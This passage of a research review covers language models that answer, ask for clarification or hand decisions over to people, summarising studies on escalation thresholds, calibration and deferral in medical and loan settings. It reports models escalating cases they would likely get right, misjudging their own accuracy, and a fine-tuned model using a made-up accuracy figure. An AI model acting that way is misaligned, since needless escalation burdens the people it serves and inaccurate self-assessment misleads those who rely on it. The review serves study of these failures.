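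In these designs the expert can answer without seeing the model's label, so the label cannot anchor her. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people AI advice. The drawback is that the machine can override her answer even on the cases it sends her, so a hospital could not say that a radiologist had decided those cases.

### Language models that can answer, ask or hand over

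The systems described so far use separate components to classify a case, choose who decides it and write guidance. A language model can do all three in one conversation. If a doctor asks whether a patient's effusion has grown, the model can answer, decline to answer, ask which earlier scan she means, or describe the fluid on both scans and leave the conclusion to her.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives precise rules for the first three. The model should answer if it can reliably give exactly one answer, even when the question has other readings. It should ask for clarification if at least two readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. It should abstain if it has no reliable answer under any reading. All three rules require the model to judge its own reliability.

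Recent evidence on that is discouraging. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The best choice follows the same rule as learning to reject. If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

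The researchers told the models how accurate a simple rule was on each type of case, then estimated the threshold accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so by this estimate the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither the size nor the type of model predicted the threshold. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its doctors.

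The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of online comment.

Stating the costs and letting the models reason at greater length raised the share of correct choices from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples raised its share to almost 100%, even on a type of task left out of the training. But those examples taught it to calculate the expected cost from an accuracy figure in the prompt, not to estimate its own accuracy. When the prompt didn't include the figure, the model used a made-up one, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

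The eight models include none of the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better. The experiment also tests rejection more than deferral, because it counts the recorded human decision as the truth. The person is therefore always right, and a model never has to estimate whether she would do worse than it would.

Other studies reach similar conclusions about reliability. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fail on questions that have no answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) lets a small model pass a task to a larger one partway through its answer and finds that the cost of doing so depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimate of success is.

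Developers can also get a confidence estimate without asking the model for one. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that recommends medication or defers to a specialist. The system revises its instructions over several rounds of learning and estimates confidence by measuring how far the resulting versions agree on a patient. Raising the confidence threshold made the remaining recommendations more accurate but left more patients for the specialist.

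That estimate still describes only the system, so to defer well a hospital would need a separate policy trained on specialists' decisions. The policy could run before the conversation starts, and the language model would write guidance only for the cases sent to a person. This order also has a practical advantage, because a language model that also decides when to defer may state a diagnosis before handing the case over, and the doctor will already have read it.
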